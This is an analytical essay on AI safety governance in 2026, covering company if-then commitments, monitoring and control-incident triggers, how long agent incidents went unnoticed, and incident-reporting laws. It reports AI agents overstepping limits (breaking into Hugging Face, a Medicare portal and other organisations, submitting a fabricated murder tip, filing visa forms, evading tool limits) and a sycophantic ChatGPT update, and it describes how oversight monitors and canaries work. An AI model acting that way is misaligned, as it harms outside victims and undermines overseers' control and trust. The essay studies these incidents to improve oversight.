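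OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It then planned a general release with limits on advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get access for that work first, followed by defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch some of the rest. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defenders' work.

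OpenAI wrote a threshold in April 2025, applied it sixteen months later to a valuable product, and accepted the resulting delays. This is evidence that a voluntary trigger can affect what a company does. But OpenAI had prepared the trigger much better than the response. For a Critical model, its framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

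On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite the same day. By then, some Astra work had stopped and some was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI wrote these controls and judged that it had met them within a few weeks, with a product waiting, though it could fairly reply that they were the missing standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the 2025 version generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and in August 2026 that gap left the company to decide for itself how much assurance was enough.

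### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean it would pause if it had to.

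Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

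For the most capable models, what Anthropic thinks every company should do differs greatly from what it commits to do itself. It thinks any company whose model could double the pace of AI progress should be able to make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, records of all critical development work, and an outside review of its risk report. It still commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of its serious competitors have contained the catastrophic risks but it has not yet matched them.

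Anthropic's old pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The next major version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, though it must announce any such change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

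Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others did not follow, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if Anthropic is well ahead. Two companies that would each accept strict safeguards as long as the other had them can both keep them if they start that way, and whichever weakens its safeguards first has to do so in public. If they start with weak safeguards, each may wait a long time for proof that the other has strict ones.

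When reaching a threshold triggers burdensome restrictions, a company also has a reason not to find that it has reached it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a justification for the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid reaching it, since it had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway and a rewrite of this size must have been under way for some time, but an outsider has no good way to tell whether it did.

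In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. The reports also cover models it uses internally if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they preferred honesty to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. Both points seem right, which suggests that nobody should plan around a voluntary commitment that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

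### Anthropic's proposal for governments

Karnofsky expected this problem in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation behind them. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026), written mainly for the American federal government, proposes a form that regulation could take.

Half of the proposal is a set of duties for large developers. They would apply to any company that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. It would also have to publish the results, report serious incidents, and regularly give an independent evaluator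 access to its best models.

If the company or its evaluator found in these assessments a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency, such as allowing it to act only through the courts or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

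The other half is public investment in resilience, most of which would be useful whoever or whatever caused the damage. Governments would pay for surveillance that can detect any pathogen, including new ones, and would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. They would send engineers to water utilities and regional hospitals that can't afford their own cyber defences. They would also keep spare specialised hardware for power grids in case of an attack, because replacements take a long time to make.

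This combination answers part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that countries rely on restrictions and neglect their defences. The investments don't depend on any trigger, so hospitals would be better defended even if every threshold were set in the wrong place. Anthropic admits that it has much less to suggest for resilience against loss of control.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

People can write triggers only for harms that somebody has already thought of. Karnofsky concedes that the risks now getting attention may not be the ones that matter most, and thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than damage that builds up through many small incidents.

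OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of risk are sensible for choosing which foreseen dangers to measure, but they necessarily exclude most unforeseen ones. The risk must have an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Emergent misalignment would have failed the first criterion in 2024, because nobody knew that training a model on insecure code could lead it to give malicious advice. Clinicians' gradual loss of skill would fail because it is slow. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria.

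*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people do write down the right warning signs but then get used to them. It gives the example of a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and the paper argues that companies should honour the commitments they would have made. The argument has some force, but it is easy to invent an old promise once everyone knows what happened. A promise that loose would also have halted the industry over a laboratory experiment designed to provoke deception. A company could reduce both problems by publishing precisely worded commitments early and explaining any changes.

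### Triggers that don't name a harm

A company could instead restrict a system when the company no longer understands or controls it, regardless of how much damage the system might do. OpenAI built such a trigger after its agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. At the time of the attack, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical and was not monitoring every run in which a model used tools.

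Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

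This kind of trigger works without anyone knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, so it covers much more than a list of dangerous capabilities does. It still leaves large gaps and would miss some of the harms already described.

| Harm | Would a capability threshold have caught it? | Would a control-incident trigger have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that invented false identities | Only if tests had already put the model over a threshold | Yes, if someone was monitoring its actions |
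| Emergent misalignment | No, because giving malicious advice takes no new capability | No, because the model only answered questions |
| The insulin shortage | No, because ordering stock is not a dangerous capability | No, because every agent stayed within its permissions |
| Clinicians' loss of skill | No | No, because the AI worked as intended |

An even broader trigger would be any important result that nobody can explain, such as the model's rating of its own alignment at 40 out of 100, or insulin orders that triple while prescriptions stay flat. Each such result could oblige someone to investigate it by a set date, though halting a company's work every time would be absurd.

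The response should also depend on how often the alarm is false. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent tasks a day and its monitors wrongly raise the highest alarm once in 10,000 tasks, or five times a day. If each false alarm stops a single task for half an hour, little work is lost, but if each one stops all training, the company will never finish a model. Under one workable rule, the company would pause only the affected activity at first, and widen the pause if it still could not explain the incident after a week.

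In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another threshold that names no particular harm. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each agreed level of general capability, and that the first level would depend on whether they could still reliably monitor their models. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published. The idea is promising, because being unable to monitor models makes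 almost every other danger worse, but the measurements aren't ready to support a rule that binds competitors.

OpenAI has gone further in its own practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. These requirements may well be wise, but they are preventive, because they apply to every advanced model whether or not anyone has found a problem. In general, a trigger that covers more unforeseen harms has to require less specific evidence, which makes the middle view less acceptable to people who doubt the danger.

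### What defenders say

Karnofsky responds to the problem of foresight by arguing that different dangers often call for the same safeguards. Strong security for a model's parameters helps against terrorists and foreign spies, and probably against some threats that nobody has listed. The events of 2026 partly support him. The isolation and monitoring that OpenAI built because of cyber risks would also restrain an agent that misbehaved for an unrelated reason, but they would do nothing about the fuel prices or the insulin.

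Defenders also regard the early commitments as prototypes. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that could never revise a threshold would be stuck with its first guesses. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since version 3.0. At least one revision added outside scrutiny by letting the trust that helps oversee the company request external reviews. Williams and Freund report that company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

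Law could also reduce the pressure to move thresholds, since a company loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop at the same point. OpenAI made this argument in November, citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. Anthropic's June proposal would penalise a company that lied about following its safety framework, but the company would still write the framework and choose the process for changing it. The independent evaluator is a partial check, because it could report a significant risk of catastrophe regardless of where the company had set its thresholds. A stricter law might let companies tighten a threshold at any time, but require an outside body to approve any loosening once a model was close to it.

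## Are new harms noticed in time?

A trigger works only once somebody notices the finding that should set it off. People who prefer to monitor and mitigate harms depend even more on noticing them, because they let systems into use first. In 2026, AI companies often took weeks or months to notice what their own agents had done to outsiders, and sometimes an outsider noticed first. Harms that build up slowly across millions of users can take years to measure.

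### Who is in a position to notice

Testing before release is usually the cheapest way to find a harm, because the developer can still change the model before the public relies on it. After release, a company that runs its model as an online service can search conversations and agents' logs for signs of harm, but these records often don't show what happened after the model acted. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have these records. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including businesses that build and deploy agents using other companies' models.

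Outside researchers may look for things that a company has no reason or no wish to look for. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Victims are also well placed to notice harms, but they may not realise that an AI was responsible or that the same thing has happened to others.

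Incident databases help with that last problem by putting separate cases side by side. Editors at the AI Incident Database group news stories about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. Researchers can use either to learn that something has happened before, but not how often it happens, because nobody records the uses that went well.

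Even the number of cases is uncertain. Four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga. The article's own tally, which adds other documented cases, is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

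Mandatory reporting depends on somebody first finding a harm. It then passes that finding to an official who can compare it with other cases. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this formal notification from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

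### A harm that occurs once in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations before release. The developer has about a 1% chance of seeing the advice at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). If people then hold 100 million conversations with the chatbot, it will give the advice about 100 times.

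The developer would have to test about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the advice even once. Drug companies have the same difficulty. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including anyone who suffers it.

Testing the right subject helps more than running a bigger test. If the testers guess which subject brings out the dangerous advice, and it appears in one in a thousand conversations on that subject, then 10,000 such conversations will produce about ten cases. But the testers have to think of the subject first, and nobody has done that when the harm is unforeseen.

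After release, somebody has to find the 100 cases among 100 million conversations. Suppose an automated monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will then flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, and a person would have to read more than a thousand flagged conversations for each real case. If a second, more careful monitor removed all but one in a thousand of the false alarms and kept most of the real cases, fewer than 200 conversations would be left, which a small team could read in a few days. The system that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack has layers like these.

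Such monitors still require some idea of what to look for. A company can instead group similar conversations and examine any group it didn't expect. Anthropic described such a tool, Clio, in 2024. It revealed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But a hundred cases scattered among 100 million conversations might be too few to form a noticeable group.

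Anthropic's figures show how much an incident rate depends on what is counted. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs (Fortune, 2026). A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a much wider search brought the total to four, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure gives the chance that a customer's agent will misbehave, because Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in the tests where the incidents happened, and the 481 million transcripts probably include many in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

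### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had left so much evidence that a person looking at their traffic during those three days would almost certainly have noticed. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

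Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

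In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar puts the delay at roughly four months from the breach. Both figures could be right if Google learned of the breach around July.

In the best-documented delay, Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about a murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a tip written as if from someone who might have information. Anthropic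 found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it, although it was in the website's records, marked as spam.

| Incident | Occurred | Noticed | Victim told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face no later than 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face found the breach itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
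| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | By early July | By OpenAI, about a month before it told the government | 84 days after the breach | By 23 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months after the breach |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | By Anthropic on 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic also found its other break-ins outside routine checks. It searched the 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Rep. Casar's office pressed the company to say whether these were the only incidents. In August, while compiling material for METR, Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. They included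 a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as SecurityWeek reports, so that incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

There had been some warning before the four incidents. Anthropic identified two recurring problems in them. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, but it had not yet seen what they could lead to.

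Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) added a larger group of less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted forms it should not have, accessed data that was restricted or required payment, and got around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a model that was supposed to complete a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August, none of which the department processed.

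Anthropic says that these lesser cases had minimal real-world impact, and the facts of the visa forms and the police tip support this. Their small impact may also help explain why nobody noticed them, since serious harms usually attract attention. But Anthropic didn't choose whether the tip would be harmless. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" "unacceptable" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Even a week's delay would be far too long for a program that doubles every six hours.

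Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic noticed the tip, which took 72 days. The company told the police nine days later. If a rule had required it to report within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October, 75 days after the event instead of 81. In the Medicare case, OpenAI seems to have taken nearly two months to notice and another month to tell the government. A deadline would have helped more there, but noticing still took longer than reporting. Deadlines that run from discovery also give companies a slight reason not to look for harms.

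These delays come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they probably make detection look better than it is. An expert Reuters consulted suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

### Chatbots and mental health

After an incident involving an AI agent, investigators can usually point to a particular action in a log. Chatbots' effects on mental health can seldom be traced to a single event. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every night for three months and become more withdrawn. His conversations may not contain a single message that a monitor would flag, and he might have become more withdrawn even without the chatbot.

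OpenAI published estimates of the scale of distress among its users in October 2025, nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its figures might change significantly. Clinicians who judged whether the same answers were acceptable agreed only 71–77% of the time.

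The estimates count ChatGPT users in distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis. ChatGPT may have helped some of them. Researchers need a comparison to find out whether it makes people worse.

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal intent from 0.15% to 0.16%. With 800 million users, that is 80,000 more people each week, but no doctor or relative could tell which people they were. A researcher who studied 10,000 users would expect 15 cases with the old version and 16 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, the researcher would need about 2.4 million users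 in each of two groups. A large AI company can run that comparison by giving different versions to different users, but hardly anyone outside the company can.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively and endorse their bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update about three days later, after users complained. Users could see the flattery in a single answer, but they would have had nothing comparable to complain about if a subtler change had left some of them a little more isolated after six months.

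A law that requires companies to report individual incidents does little to help officials notice this kind of harm. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, instead requires yearly figures from operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services. An official could notice a rise in that number even if no single case looked unusual. The rise might mean that more users were in crisis, or only that the company had become better at offering help, so the state would also need to know how the company decides when to refer users.

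### What companies have to report

As of 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly required a company to report an agent's escape from a test. General laws cover some of the possible consequences. CNA explains that publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Most of the reported agent attacks exposed no personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone.

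The rules written specifically for AI differ mostly in what counts as an incident.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", nearly all involving injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Take effect at the beginning of 2027 |
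| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety incidents at companies that train the most capable models | Would depend on the final law | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| Federal key practices of 16 October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | Voluntary |

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's law, SB 53, covers the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and caused no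 harm on that scale.

SB 53 has one provision that applies even without damage. A company must report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Someone could argue that this provision applied because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their honesty. They would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. So SB 53, which was intended to reveal dangerous failures, did not require a report of the year's best-known one.

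The EU's reporting threshold is also uncertain. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU has therefore gone further than California, although it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

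Matias and Zhang object that New York's RAISE Act decides which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them. The act might not cover a modest open model, even if it runs an agent with access to a company's payments. They would rather judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

Several bills in Congress would create a federal reporting duty. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one, introduced on 25 June, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. CNA mentions a proposal to require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as an attempt to evade human oversight. Such reports could be required before any damage occurs.

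The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, combines incident reports with reviews by independent organisations. It would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its definition of an incident would then matter more than any state's. In September, its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

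### Control incidents and near misses

In response to Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House told AI companies that notifying the government was "not optional", though no statute clearly supported that demand. A week later, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. They set out the federal definition of a control incident, which covers significant uninstructed actions even if they cause no damage.

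An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company and involves no hacking. National Law Review lists examples such as moving physical equipment without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this standard.

The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model not to take steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The definition includes implicit limits, and any reasonable operator would expect an agent not to invent evidence about a murder. But whether one message in a spam folder is "significant" is a matter of judgement, and if companies may make that judgement themselves, they will probably report different things.

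The federal definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused. In a *prompt injection*, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. If the agent then leaks a file, the agencies treat the leak as instructed. An agent that follows an attacker's orders needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its task unprompted, so the distinction is useful to researchers who study why agents misbehave, but it is little use to the owner of the leaked file. TechRadar complains more generally that the practices are addressed mainly to the companies that train and test agents, although none of the outside victims it lists were training or testing agents when an agent reached them.

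The practices also cover near misses. Suppose an agent tries to send a file to an outside address and a network filter blocks it. Nobody is harmed, and the company doesn't have to report the attempt to any state. But if five companies record the same attempt in a month, they have good reason to suspect a common weakness before any file gets out. The agencies ask companies to share near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, and to explain why the agent acted as it did.

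The agencies also advise companies to monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They recommend planting *canaries*, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches them, and keeping agents away from the monitors and their logs. These practices could shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, which is the first and longest part of the delay, but no company has to adopt them. The agencies' advice on shutting agents down and restarting them applies later, during containment.

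### Seven changes, and the fear of being sued

GovAI published its proposals in September, before the federal practices appeared. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent did something;
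5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out *safe harbours*, which protect those who report from some legal consequences;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The second change is important because most of the incidents in the table happened while someone was testing a model. Better identification would help victims like Hugging Face find out whom to call. The sponsors of a related proposal in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, want NIST to develop guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

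Preserving data is urgent because organisations typically keep their security logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 84 days, which would have left an organisation with that policy less than a week to save its records of the first day. Google's delay was four months, by which time such an organisation would have already deleted those records.

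None of the seven directly requires a company to look for incidents it doesn't know about. Lawmakers could add this duty, for example by requiring a company to check a random sample of its agents' logs each month and report how many it checked and what it found. Regulators could use the number checked to estimate how often incidents occur. A regulator that asks for every near miss may receive thousands of reports of blocked connections and have no time to read the important ones. Full reports of serious cases and monthly counts of the rest would be easier to use.

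Companies have an understandable reason to say little about incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those facts to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor also needs them to prove a case. National Law Review already advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the available legal protections against disclosure. Matias and Zhang think New York's law also gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

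Protecting people who report their own mistakes can help reveal new harms, and American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

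This would be hard to copy for AI because only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. A safe harbour could also protect a careless company from people it had hurt. Lawmakers could limit that danger by barring only the report as evidence, so that courts could still use the underlying logs. They could also protect only companies that report soon after discovering the harm and tell the victim as well. A company could then report early without having to defend every sentence in court if parts of the report turned out to be wrong. That would have removed one reason for OpenAI to finish its investigation before it wrote to Australia.

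## Can harms be contained and repaired once noticed?

Noticing a harm late matters less if somebody can still undo it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip, but the police had never acted on it, so a message to them was enough to correct it. A message would not stop a virus that had been spreading between people for 72 days. So whether it is safe to release a system first and deal with its harms later depends on the harm and on who has to act to stop it.

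### Avoidance, defence and remedy

As in their phishing example, Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures that work after an AI capability has spread into three groups: those that avoid the misuse, those that defend against the attempt, and those that remedy the damage. The threat of prison counts as avoidance because it deters people beforehand, even though a court acts only after the crime.

Another of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Such a group may be more willing than a government to attack, since it has less to fear from retaliation. The attack is realistic, because hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI. Governments could practise avoidance by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. Utilities could defend themselves by using AI to find and fix flaws in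 their systems, and by warning one another of intrusions. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and compensation for victims.

Many remedies work only for a limited time. Suppose a hospital's generator has fuel for three days. The hospital loses little if engineers restart the grid on the second day, but if they need a week, it loses power on the fourth day unless someone delivers more fuel. The generator and drills for restarting the grid are therefore worth much more together than separately.

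Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as aids to brainstorming and don't claim to have weighed their merits. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Societies have done this before, but slowly. Road deaths began to fall only around 1970, after more than half a century of driving. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall, which came even as the number of vehicles kept growing, to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly.

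### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can undo a mistake faster than almost anyone else. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

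Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

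OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The trial with a small share of users measured things like thumbs-up clicks and which answers people preferred, and a flattering model does well on both. OpenAI was therefore checking the update with much the same signal that had helped cause the problem. It has since added tests for flattery and says it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the other figures look good.

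Restoring the old model stopped the flattery but could not undo what people had done on the updated model's advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to quit a job or stop taking a medicine, that would be 5,000 people, and OpenAI could not have identified most of them.

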